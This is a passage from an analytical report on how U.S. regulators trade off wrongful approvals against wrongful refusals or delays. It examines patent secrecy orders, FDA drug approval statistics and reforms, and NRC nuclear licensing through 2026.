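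The yearly limit ends few secrecy orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* shows that the government imposed 674 orders in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and lifted 81, none of them in 2021. The number in force rose to 6,471, compared with nearly 2,400 in 1951. According to the encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*, agencies need not renew orders each year during a declared war or national emergency, so the limit does not apply when officials are likely to impose the most secrecy.

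New orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in 2024, almost half of them at the Navy's request. They then seem to have fallen to 102 in 2025, according to *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an unsigned web page. The USPTO received about 475,000 new applications that year (USPTO, 2026), so the rate was again close to one in 5,000. Outsiders cannot check whether these orders are justified, because the government has not released its criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out.

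### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Peacetime orders also appear to suppress later invention. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so they looked at the older patents that the secret ones built on. They matched each older patent with another of the same class and year that had as many citations up to the date of the order, but where the later patent building on it was not secret.

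If the follow-up stayed secret for more than three years, the older patent received 1.35 fewer citations during that time, a drop of about 41 percent from the average of 3.3. The drop is 29 percent under a different statistical model. The loss did not reverse in the five years after publication. Orders that lasted less than a year had no detectable effect, which is expected because the patent office at the time kept all applications confidential until it granted a patent, usually after about two years.

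Citations also fell among companies that did no research for the Defense Department, which makes it less likely that the drop occurred only because military suppliers stopped patenting. But matching cannot rule out every unobserved difference between research that the military wants to hide and research that it does not. The study also covers only orders that the government eventually lifted, after four years on average. The effect of the thousands of orders still in force could be larger or smaller, and nobody outside the government can measure it until those inventions are published.

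## Drug approval by the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Since the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, a company has had to show that a new drug is safe and, through well-controlled trials, that it works. A miss means approving a harmful or useless drug, and a false alarm means refusing or delaying one that would have helped patients. Unlike an unread secret, a delayed drug has a company behind it that knows what the delay costs, and the drug is often already on sale in another country.

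### Visible and invisible victims

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a web page by critics of the agency, makes the usual case against it using the example of a boy named Tommy. If a new drug makes Tommy gravely ill, reporters film him in his hospital bed, and people blame the officials who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents will probably never learn that the drug existed. The critics add that complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews tend to correct a bad approval, but a wrongful delay can last for years without any pressure to end it.

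Henry Miller, a former FDA official, described in an article for the Hoover Institution how he led the review of human insulin, the first drug made by gene splicing, in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Miller waited until the supervisor went on holiday and persuaded the supervisor's boss to take the risk and sign. Miller uses the story to argue for handing much of the FDA's work to private reviewers.

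Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths from either mistake. In a memorandum that other experts disputed, the FDA epidemiologist David Graham attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003 to the painkiller Vioxx. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the late arrival of the heart drug alprenolol, a beta-blocker, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. If both estimates are right, the delay killed about as many people per year as Vioxx did. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), call Wardell's figure plausible but note that he used no rigorous statistical method and that they knew of nobody who had confirmed it.

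### The Senate hearings of 1974

Critics often quote Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, as complaining in 1974 that Congress held countless hearings about drugs the agency had approved and none about drugs it had failed to approve. An FDA biography confirms that frequent hearings troubled the agency during his term. But the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974) prints in full the prepared statement he gave two Senate subcommittees that August, and the complaint is not in it. He did tell the senators that in difficult cases "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety."

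The hearing dealt with both kinds of mistake. Senator Edward Kennedy opened it by saying that some critics blamed the FDA's slowness for keeping treatments from Americans, while others blamed its laxity for letting unsafe drugs onto the market. He promised to examine both complaints.

Eleven current and former FDA scientists testified the day before Schmidt. According to Kennedy's summary of their evidence, managers had never overturned their approvals and had questioned their judgement only when they refused a drug. All of them had later moved to work outside their fields. If they were right, the pressure inside the agency favoured approval. Kennedy's staff had picked them after searching FDA files, so their experience may not have been typical.

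Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau, denied that it handled approvals and refusals differently. He also said no responsible manager wanted his name attached to "some future drug disaster". By his account, the paperwork by then made refusal harder than approval, because a refusal letter had to list the drug's deficiencies and could be challenged in court, while an approval letter was easy to write. In the 1960s the procedure had favoured refusal, because approvals needed the commissioner's signature and more junior officials could turn a drug down. Companies responded by appealing to the commissioner, and Crout thought these appeals had caused some of the trouble the scientists described.

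The senators also wanted to know whether the 1962 law had deprived Americans of useful drugs. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1974 that the law had cut the yearly flow of new drugs by about 60 percent and delayed them by two years or more. Schmidt agreed that the flow had fallen to between a third and a quarter of its 1950s level. But he showed that the decline began before 1962, also happened in Europe, and was much steeper for drugs offering little or no improvement. The number of new drugs offering at least a modest improvement had stayed roughly constant since the mid-1950s, though the ratings behind this count came mostly from the FDA's own staff, and the agency called them tentative.

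Americans could not buy 590 drugs that companies were selling in five other countries. Schmidt said that only one of these, a treatment for a bone disease, was a breakthrough with no equally effective American alternative. He conceded that some of the others were more convenient or had a better balance of benefit and risk. However, this was the FDA's own judgement, and a list of foreign drugs leaves out any that companies never developed because trials cost too much.

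Fear of criticism seems to have been only one cause of delay. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, investigated long approval times. The major causes it listed included vague FDA guidelines, incomplete applications and companies' slowness in correcting those applications. The other factors it listed included intense scrutiny by Congress and consumers, and the FDA's conservative approach.

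### Weighing the errors by disease

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) offers a more direct statistical test of whether the FDA is too cautious. It calculates how strict a drug trial should be for each of 25 deadly diseases. An earlier version under the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) explains the method in detail.

A drug with no effect will sometimes pass a trial by luck. The usual standard limits the chance of this to 2.5 percent, so about 25 of every 1,000 useless drugs tested would pass. A stricter limit would stop more useless drugs but would also fail more good ones unless the trials were larger.

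Montazerhodjat and Lo choose the limit by comparing what each mistake costs a patient. They measure the severity of a disease on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

Years lived with a disability count for more when the disability is worse. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, and prostate cancer, which doctors can treat much better, has 0.05. This severity measures the harm per patient of refusing a drug that works. The harm of approving a useless drug with side effects is calculated by applying the same formula to people harmed by medical treatment in general, which gives 0.07 for every disease.

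A wrongful refusal therefore does about ten times as much harm as a wrongful approval when the drug treats pancreatic cancer, but somewhat less harm than a wrongful approval when it treats prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also count the harm done during the trial, when some patients take a useless drug or everyone waits for a good one. They then find the trial size and the limit that together minimise the expected harm.

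| Disease | Severity | Best limit on useless drugs passing |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The figures come from the 2015 version. The published study gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

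A limit as loose as 27.9 percent could make sense for pancreatic cancer, for which they recommend a trial with 1,027 patients in each group. In a trial of that size, 25 of every 1,000 useless drugs pass under the usual limit, and about 190 of every 1,000 effective drugs fail. Under the looser limit, 279 useless drugs pass, but only about 12 effective ones fail. Approving the 254 extra useless drugs does about 18 units of harm, at 0.07 each, while approving the 180 or so extra effective drugs prevents about 127 units, at 0.71 each. If the disease were only as severe as prostate cancer, approving those same effective drugs would prevent just 9 units of harm, and the looser limit would do more harm than good.

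Under the threshold formula, the FDA should refuse a pancreatic cancer drug only if, after the trial, the drug is more than about 91 percent likely to be useless. For a prostate cancer drug, the threshold is about 42 percent.

The usual 2.5 percent is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, which are diabetes, breast cancer, prostate cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic lung disease. Those five account for about three-quarters of the cases in the study. One would expect an agency that feared only misses to be too strict for all 25 diseases. Applying a single rule to very different diseases should produce errors in both directions, just as a fixed penalty ratio was too strict for a medical device and too lax for a toy.

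The rule may come more from habit than from fear. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, the usual limits came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product wastes it but does not deprive a dying patient of treatment. They also calculated that, in a trial that detects 90 percent of effective drugs, a disease would justify the usual limit if it had a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

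### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, the harm from refusing an effective drug equals the full burden of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it. But many cancer drugs only add some months of life. If a pancreatic cancer drug relieved a tenth of the burden, the best limit in a trial of the same size would fall from 28 percent to about 8 percent. That is still looser than the usual limit, but by much less.

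Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that a drug entering the trial has an even chance of working. If four in five such drugs did not work, the best limit for pancreatic cancer would be about 14 percent. If side effects were twice as bad as Montazerhodjat and Lo assume, the best limit would be about 20 percent. They accept that better data from earlier trials could replace both assumptions.

Patients with the same disease also differ in how severe it is. The severity of 0.05 for prostate cancer is an average over everyone living with it, including men whose disease is under control. A man whose cancer has spread and stopped responding to treatment may have as much reason to accept a risky drug as someone with pancreatic cancer, and a limit of 1.2 percent would be too strict for him.

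Most importantly, the study tests a statistical convention, but FDA officials also use judgement. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, cite a survey of 912 applications in which the agency sometimes approved a drug on a second review because it had reinterpreted the same evidence. An FDA lawyer told Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, that thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. That is only one lawyer's opinion, but it suggests that the staff considered a drug's benefits when they judged its dangers. The agency may therefore be less rigid than the 2.5 percent limit implies.

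### How companies respond to a strict test

The calculation also takes the drugs as given, although a looser test would change which drugs companies choose to submit. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, imagines a company that knows its drug is useless but would profit from approval anyway. The company gains from running a trial if

chance of passing × profit from approval > cost of the trial

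To deter companies from testing drugs they don't believe in, the regulator must keep the chance of approving a useless drug below the trial's cost divided by the profit from approval. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, that chance must be below 5 percent. At 2.5 percent, a useless drug would earn $25 million on average, less than the cost of the trial. At 27.9 percent, it would earn $279 million on average, and companies would have good reason to test such drugs. Montazerhodjat and Lo's assumption that a tested drug has an even chance of working would then be far too optimistic.

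Without such companies, Tetenov finds the usual limits very hard to justify. A regulator who cared equally about both kinds of mistake, and took the size of each into account, would choose whichever treatment did better in the trial, which is equivalent to a limit of 50 percent. Giving wrongful approvals three times as much weight would lower the limit to 34 percent. A limit of 5 percent would require giving them 102 times as much weight.

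His argument does not require the same strictness for every drug. If approval were worth only $150 million because few people had the disease, any limit below 33 percent would deter the company, so 27.9 percent would be strict enough. His rule and the disease-burden model could therefore agree about a rare, deadly disease, unless companies could charge enough to make even a small market very profitable.

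It is unclear how often companies know before a trial that their drug is useless. Tetenov extends his result to companies that are unsure, but the case for deterrence is strongest if the supply of bad proposals is almost unlimited. Companies abandon many drugs themselves. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of these to the FDA, although some of the others were still in development.

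Carpenter and Ting use a model to show how companies' choices can affect the agency's mistakes. In the model, a company knows more about its drug than the regulator does and decides after each experiment whether to apply, continue testing or give up. Testing is a heavier financial burden for a small company, so the regulator suspects that one applying early may have stopped testing to save money. It therefore refuses more of these applications, including some for good drugs. After long testing, the regulator is more trusting, because a small company would be unlikely to keep paying to test a drug it thought was bad, and more of the regulator's wrongful approvals then involve small companies.

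They tested the predictions about bad approvals on 196 drugs that the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, measuring error by the length of the serious warnings added to each drug's label after approval. Among larger companies' drugs with long development times, those from the most experienced companies had shorter warnings added, as the model predicts. The evidence on drugs with short development times is weaker, because the clearest result comes from only 18 drugs. But if the model is right, a regulator can make different mistakes about different companies without being biased towards either approval or refusal.

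Carpenter and Ting did not test wrongful refusals because there were too few drugs that the FDA had permanently refused and that succeeded abroad. The FDA eventually approves most drugs that other rich countries approve, so its false alarms are mostly delays, which foreign sales help to reveal. Carpenter and Ting point out that if every country wrongly refused a drug, it would be almost impossible to know.

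### Patients who could see the delay

AIDS is the clearest counterexample to the claim that nobody punishes the FDA for delay. Patients knew they were dying and that researchers were testing treatments, and they formed groups that watched the FDA closely and publicised its delays. Miller writes that they forced the agency to speed up approvals. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* treats AIDS as a rare exception and says that even then the criticism was not extreme, because officials could always reply that they were doing their job.

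The disease-burden model suggests that the activists had a strong case. Its 2.8 percent limit for HIV is based on figures from 2010, when effective treatments were available. Before those treatments existed, the disease was much more severe, so the best limit would have been looser.

But activism did not give every patient equal influence. Miller argues that officials sped up drugs for organised patients to avoid bad publicity, and that more valuable drugs may have received less attention because the people who needed them were not organised. Patients with a sudden illness such as a stroke have little time to organise before they need treatment, and people who will develop a disease in ten years don't yet know they will need treatment.

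Publicity can also make officials stricter. In 1999, a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Miller, the FDA stopped that trial and all the university's other gene therapy studies, and it halted similar experiments elsewhere, including two cancer studies by the drug company Schering-Plough. He considers this an overreaction because many patients had already received the same type of treatment without any deaths. But nobody had yet identified the cause, so a short pause to look for it could have been reasonable.

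Large companies can draw attention to a refusal too. In February 2026, the head of the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products refused to review Moderna's new influenza vaccine because the company had not compared it with the high-dose vaccines available to older adults. Newspapers reported the refusal almost immediately, and the FDA reversed it after a week. If the refusal was a false alarm, it was a publicly visible one, though the timing does not prove that publicity changed the decision.

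### Deadlines that companies pay for

In 1992 Congress gave the FDA a more regular reason to avoid delay. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay a fee with each application, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers. It planned to raise about $300 million in fees over five years and hire 600 people. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would review 90 percent of standard new drugs within 12 months and 90 percent of priority drugs within six.

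Companies had good reason to accept the fees, because the FDA estimated that each extra month on the market might earn a company an average of $10 million, many times the fee. Carpenter and Ting report that review times fell appreciably in the following years, while the time companies spent on clinical development did not. More staff could account for much of the improvement, so the faster reviews do not measure how strongly the deadlines alone affected officials.

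A deadline makes delay easy to measure, even if no patient knows about the drug. The shorter deadline for priority drugs also gives some weight to benefits. But both deadlines require only a decision, so a frightened official can meet them by refusing the drug or asking for more evidence. Deadlines might also rush an official into approving a drug without checking it properly.

Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and a deadline makes the FDA approve it six months sooner, saving 500 people. If the faster review also adds a 10 percent chance of approving a drug that kills 5,000 people before the FDA withdraws it, the expected loss is also 500 lives, and the deadline has no net benefit. If the added chance is only 1 percent, the expected loss is 50 lives, and the deadline would save 450 on balance.

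*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* argues that the reforms reduced delay without making bad approvals more likely. More drugs were withdrawn in the years after the law, but the critics say this was only because the FDA had approved more drugs, and that the rate of withdrawals had not risen. They fault the journalist David Willman for condemning faster approvals because of the harm from bad drugs while ignoring the lives that good drugs saved.

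An unchanged withdrawal rate is encouraging but weak evidence. If the FDA approved 30 new drugs a year and later withdrew 3 percent of them, a rise to 4.5 percent would add only about one withdrawal every two years, which could easily be due to chance. Some harms also take decades to appear. Doctors gave pregnant women the hormone diethylstilbestrol in the 1940s and 1950s, but researchers did not link it to vaginal cancer in their daughters until 1971. The withdrawal rate also excludes drugs that stay on sale with stronger warnings, and half of the 196 drugs that Carpenter and Ting studied needed serious label changes.

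Their model offers one reason to think that faster reviews need not cause more bad approvals. The fee made each application more expensive, but companies gained far more from the shorter wait, so applying became less burdensome overall. When applying is less burdensome, an application is weaker evidence that the company believes in its drug, and a regulator who understands this will examine it more sceptically. Carpenter and Ting therefore predicted that the law would reduce the number of bad approvals. However, a regulator under a deadline has less time to examine each application.

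### Draft rules for Bayesian trials

Deadlines affect how soon the FDA decides, but not how much evidence it demands. Its special programmes for serious diseases offer faster reviews, or let companies use early signs of benefit, such as a laboratory measurement, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, the FDA's descriptions of these programmes did not mention a looser statistical limit.

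The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods would allow more flexibility. These methods combine the results of a new trial with what researchers knew beforehand. If a result is three times as likely when a drug works as when it does not, a drug that had an even chance of working before the trial has a 75 percent chance afterward. If earlier trials in adults had already made the drug 80 percent likely to work in children, the same result would raise that to about 92 percent.

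Gelman and colleagues call the draft a major break with the past. When a company uses substantial earlier information in this way, the FDA would no longer insist on the standard limit on the chance that a useless drug passes. The company could propose another measure of success, such as one that weighs risks against benefits. The limit would still apply to Bayesian trials that use no substantial earlier information.

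This makes it possible to set a looser standard for a deadly disease than for a mild one, as Isakov and colleagues recommend. The draft focuses on children's medicines and rare diseases, where trials are often small and earlier evidence is especially useful, but Gelman and colleagues think the methods should suit all clinical trials.

Companies may be too optimistic about the earlier evidence. In the example, a company with no good reason to start from 80 percent could still make a weak result look strong. Gelman and colleagues want companies to state their starting assumptions clearly and show reviewers how much those assumptions affect the result. They also want companies and reviewers to agree on the measure of success before the trial. The draft gives less concrete advice about what that measure should be, so a company and its reviewers could decide case by case how much a drug's benefits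 should count.

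## Nuclear licensing in the United States

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether companies may build and run nuclear reactors in the United States. A miss is licensing a reactor that harms the public, and a false alarm is refusing, delaying or overburdening a safe one. The NRC's history is the most direct test of a benefit-weighing duty, a legal instruction to count forgone benefits when deciding what to restrict. Its predecessor had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to regulate safety only, then told it in 2024 not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily.

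### An agency that promoted what it regulated

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear energy to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and judging whether its reactors were safe. A commissioner feared in 1955 that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", as quoted in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history published by a group that promotes energy innovation. An enforcer charged only with preventing catastrophe would not have this concern, because encouraging the industry would not be part of its job.

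The following year, the AEC considered Fermi 1, a new type of reactor cooled by liquid sodium, to be built about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's chairman told Congress he had already promised to attend the groundbreaking, although the agency had not finished its safety review. Its expert advisers found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely, but the AEC granted the construction permit. When the reactor reached full power after several years of testing, a fault in the sodium circulation melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped.

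A chairman who has promised to celebrate a project is embarrassed immediately if the review stops it, whereas an accident might never happen. The chairman's incentives were therefore the reverse of those of an enforcer charged only with preventing catastrophe. They also differed from those of an official told to weigh benefits fairly, because an agency that promotes an industry can count each new plant as a success even if its risks outweigh its benefits.

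Licensing slowed even while the AEC had a duty to promote nuclear power. In the 1960s its caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. A federal appeals court then required an environmental review for every licence, which added about two years to the cases under way. Utilities were asking for quicker decisions and critics for stricter ones, and Congress responded in 1974 by giving safety to the NRC and promotion to a separate agency, a forerunner of the Department of Energy.

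### Safety as the only task

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's investigating commission, led by John Kemeny, found that the NRC had concentrated on licensing at the expense of safety. It complained of "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". Four years after the agency opened, its new legal task had not fully changed how its staff worked.

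After the accident, the NRC issued no operating licences until February 1980, put two resident inspectors at every plant and tightened its training rules. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. Growth in the number of plants may explain some of that increase, but the timing suggests that public blame for a miss made the NRC stricter than the 1974 law had. This supports the premises that misses bring punishment and that officials respond to it.

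Construction slowed too. The first reactor at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second took 13 years, from 1974 to 1987. Comparing two reactors doesn't show how much of the delay came from new rules and how much from the builder's own problems, but other plants also had long delays.

By the 1990s operators were complaining about fear of retribution from inspectors as well as about paperwork. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and that 41 percent of the plant employees it surveyed described retribution for refusing. Utilities, which had an interest in the result, had paid for the study. But the NRC's inspector general agreed in part, finding in 1995 that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on the issues most important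 to safety.

Government auditors made the opposite complaint in 1997, that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants and failed to make their owners correct safety problems. An agency can punish trivial violations while overlooking serious ones, so the strictness of its rules is a poor measure of how much risk it accepts.

The NRC did consider some costs in these decades. It adopted efficiency as one of its Principles of Good Regulation in 1991 and used cost-benefit analysis when considering new requirements for existing plants. But no law required it to count what the public lost when a company gave up on building a reactor.

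### Why utilities stopped building

In his 2025 executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, President Trump blamed the agency for much of the nuclear industry's decline. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, and the NRC has authorised only a fraction of that number since.

However, the NRC can approve only the applications it receives. Utilities were already ordering fewer reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, and they ordered none in the years after 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, while labour and borrowing had become more expensive.

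Nuclear power got a second chance in the 2000s. Congress offered loan guarantees and tax incentives, the NRC's budget rose from $669 million in 2005 to over $1 billion in 2010, and its staff grew by about a third. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Then the recession reduced demand for electricity, shale drilling made gas cheap, and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan revived public fear. Utilities finished only two of the new reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia. Longstreth and colleagues conclude that the revival collapsed before it fully tested the NRC.

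Regulation still added to the cost. In the 1970s, new rules on emergency cooling closed one plant and forced slow redesigns of others. At Vogtle, the builders found 180 small but necessary design changes, each of which required a formal licence amendment. Such costs can also discourage companies from applying at all, and counts of refusals miss these cases. Longstreth and colleagues do not estimate how many reactors each cause prevented, so we cannot use the fall in construction to measure the NRC's false alarms.

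### A threat to cut the budget by a third

In 1998 the NRC's chair faced a penalty for too much caution when Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it began to regulate according to measured risk and performance. At a Senate hearing that July, the head of the nuclear industry's main trade group described nearly 20 years of failed attempts at reform. NRC staff came to call this period the agency's "near-death experience".

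The NRC suspended its old inspection programme and tested a new one at eight reactors. Since 2000, under its Reactor Oversight Process, it has graded each problem by its importance for safety and matched its response to the grade. Industry praised the change, and so did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC.

The threat probably sped up a reform that was already under way. The NRC had formally endorsed the underlying methods in 1995, and its chair, Shirley Jackson, told Domenici that the agency was already developing such an approach. The new process also does not explain the industry's recovery in reliability. American plants ran just over 60 percent of the time in the 1980s and had begun to exceed 90 percent by 2000, when the process was only starting.

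The episode suggests that a legislature can punish an agency for overcaution without proof that any particular alarm was false. But a budget cut hurts the whole agency and has little effect on the inspector who demands an unnecessary repair. The new grading system addressed that problem directly by limiting how severely an inspector could treat a minor fault.

### What "efficient" means

The Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy (ADVANCE) Act, which became law in July 2024, gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement. The new statement had to commit the agency to regulation that is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also had to stay consistent with older laws, which require reasonable assurance that the public is adequately protected.

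"Efficient" here could mean only avoiding waste, or it could mean that benefits must justify costs. Suppose a reactor already meets the basic safety standard, and a second backup pump would cost $50 million and prevent an expected $5 million of harm. Under the first reading, the NRC could still require the pump if it reviewed the design promptly and no cheaper pump would do the same job, but under the second it could not.

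The agency's lawyers preferred the first reading. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Updating NRC Mission Statement* (2025) describes four possible mission statements outlined in the General Counsel's advice to the commissioners, *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act* (Clark 2024). An NRC summary of that advice says that weighing social costs and benefits was outside the agency's legal authority and inconsistent with its non-promotional role. On this view, "efficient" meant what it had meant in the NRC's own principles since 1991. Christopher Hanson, then the chair, also stressed in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* that Congress had not changed the agency's independence or expanded its authority. If they were right, the Act had not created a duty to weigh benefits.

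In January 2025 the commissioners adopted a mission statement that went further in tone. The old one said that the NRC licenses and regulates to protect the public. The new one says the agency protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, "for the benefit of society and the environment". World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* prints the two side by side.

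The staff guidance in *Mission Alignment* (2025), an NRC report to Congress, encourages reviewers to start from "yes", ask what can go right as well as wrong, and accept an appropriate amount of risk. It also asks managers to tolerate honest mistakes, which lowers the penalty for a miss in the threshold formula. But it defines efficiency as using no more time and resources than necessary, and it gives no method for comparing a reactor's benefits with its dangers.

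Courts may not accept the NRC's reading of "efficient" in the Act. In June 2024, after Congress had passed the Act but before President Biden signed it, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that courts must decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. They had previously accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues argue in *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) that judges would probably take "efficient" to require a cost-benefit analysis, as they did in a 2011 case about financial regulation.

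Each decision would then need an estimate of an accident's probability multiplied by its harm (*pH* in the threshold formula) to compare with the benefits. Joslin and colleagues expect some traditional practices to fail that test, such as safety margins whose extra cost exceeds the harm they prevent. New kinds of reactor would be especially hard to judge because they have little operating history. An analyst could avoid estimating *p* by assuming that the worst accident is certain, but few designs could then pass.

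Joslin and colleagues' forecast about the courts could be wrong. The Act specifies what the commission must put in its mission statement, so a judge might decide that it sets no standard for an individual licence. If they are right, the duty would at last be enforceable. A start-up could sue over a rule whose costs exceeded its benefits, and a reactor's neighbours could sue over a licence that failed the same test.

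### Executive Order 14300

President Trump's order of May 23, 2025 is more explicit about benefits. It requires the NRC, when licensing reactors, to consider the economic and national security benefits of more plentiful and innovative nuclear power, as well as safety, health and the environment. But a later president can withdraw the order, and it cannot override the safety standard that Congress set.

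The order also accuses the NRC of "ignoring the reality that substitute forms of energy production also carry risk". This is the argument about *q*, the danger that a ban creates. Suppose that a reactor would cause an expected 0.01 deaths a year and that, without it, a coal plant would run instead and kill 20 people a year through air pollution. Refusing the reactor would then cause a net increase of nearly 20 deaths a year. These numbers are invented, but Longstreth and colleagues report that nuclear power is far safer than coal and about as safe as renewable energy. The argument is therefore weaker where a wind farm would replace the reactor.

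*Executive Order 14300* requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide within 18 months whether a company may build and run a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC's *Efficiency in Action* slides show that the agency adopted review schedules of 12 to 18 months on the day of the order. Legally binding deadlines require further rules.

Fees may give the NRC a reason to meet the deadlines. The agency bills applicants by the hour, so applicants used to pay for any extra time it spent being cautious. Since October 2026, fixed caps have limited what it can charge for many reviews. This makes long reviews costly for the NRC, although the cap doesn't depend on how much a reactor is needed.

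The order also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations, with a focus on "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The NRC published one major rule, Part 53, in March 2026. It lets developers of new kinds of reactor base more of their safety case on an analysis of that reactor's own risks. The older rules assumed a conventional water-cooled plant. But Congress had asked for Part 53 in a law that took effect in 2019, so the rule did not result from the 2024 Act or the order.

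The NRC had completed two narrower rules under the order by January 2026. It issued its main proposals on July 1, 2026: a 553-page revision of how it licenses, sites and oversees reactors, according to POWER's *Executive Order 14300*, and a separate revision of its radiation rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed final versions of both for February 2027, three months after the order's deadline, so no reactor permit issued in 2026 could have depended on them.

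### How much radiation is worth preventing

The proposed radiation rules raise, on a small scale, the problem of risks too low to measure. The NRC uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is safe. If a dose of 100 units gives a person a 1 percent chance of cancer, the model implies that 1 unit gives a 0.01 percent chance. Among 10,000 workers who each received 1 unit, the model predicts one extra case of cancer, which no study could distinguish from the thousands that would occur anyway.

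A standard dating from 1972 also requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. The word "reasonably" allows operators to consider cost, but the rule sets no level at which a dose is low enough. Critics argue that operators spend far more on reducing tiny doses than any harm from those doses would justify.

Three scientists petitioned the NRC to drop the linear model in 2015. The agency refused in 2021 but conceded that it is "generally impossible" to tell whether very low doses cause any disease. In 2025, scientists at the Idaho National Laboratory recommended a higher annual limit for workers, with no duty to reduce doses below it. Katy Huff, who led the Department of Energy's nuclear office under President Biden, wants the NRC to wait for longer studies of exposed people. The industry's trade group would end that duty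 only for new reactors. The Department of Energy removed both the model and the duty from its own rules in January 2026.

The NRC's July proposal keeps the linear model but replaces the open-ended duty with graded steps for managing doses below the limit. A duty to weigh lost benefits can justify such a change even if the model is correct, because a small real harm may still cost too much to prevent. But weighing benefits cannot settle whether the harm is real, and a regulator eager to approve reactors might be tempted to conclude that it isn't.

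### Faster permits

Of four recent construction permits, the NRC issued three well ahead of its own schedule and the fourth on time.

| Project | Permit issued | Planned review | Actual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2, a test reactor in Tennessee | 2024 | 18 months | 12 months |
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | March 2026 | 27 months | 18 months |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | September 2026 | 18 months | 14 months |
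| Long Mott, Texas | November 2026 | 18 months | 18 months |

The NRC's standard schedule for a project like Kemmerer had been 36 months. The agency approved a licence renewal for the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, about half the time renewals usually took two years earlier.

These figures slightly understate how long licensing takes, because the NRC starts counting when it formally begins a review. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied for Clinch River in May 2025, but the count began in July, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). Longstreth and colleagues warn that agencies short of staff can meet a deadline by delaying the start of a review. Even counted from the date of application, Clinch River took about 16 months, far less than the 1970 average of 37 months.

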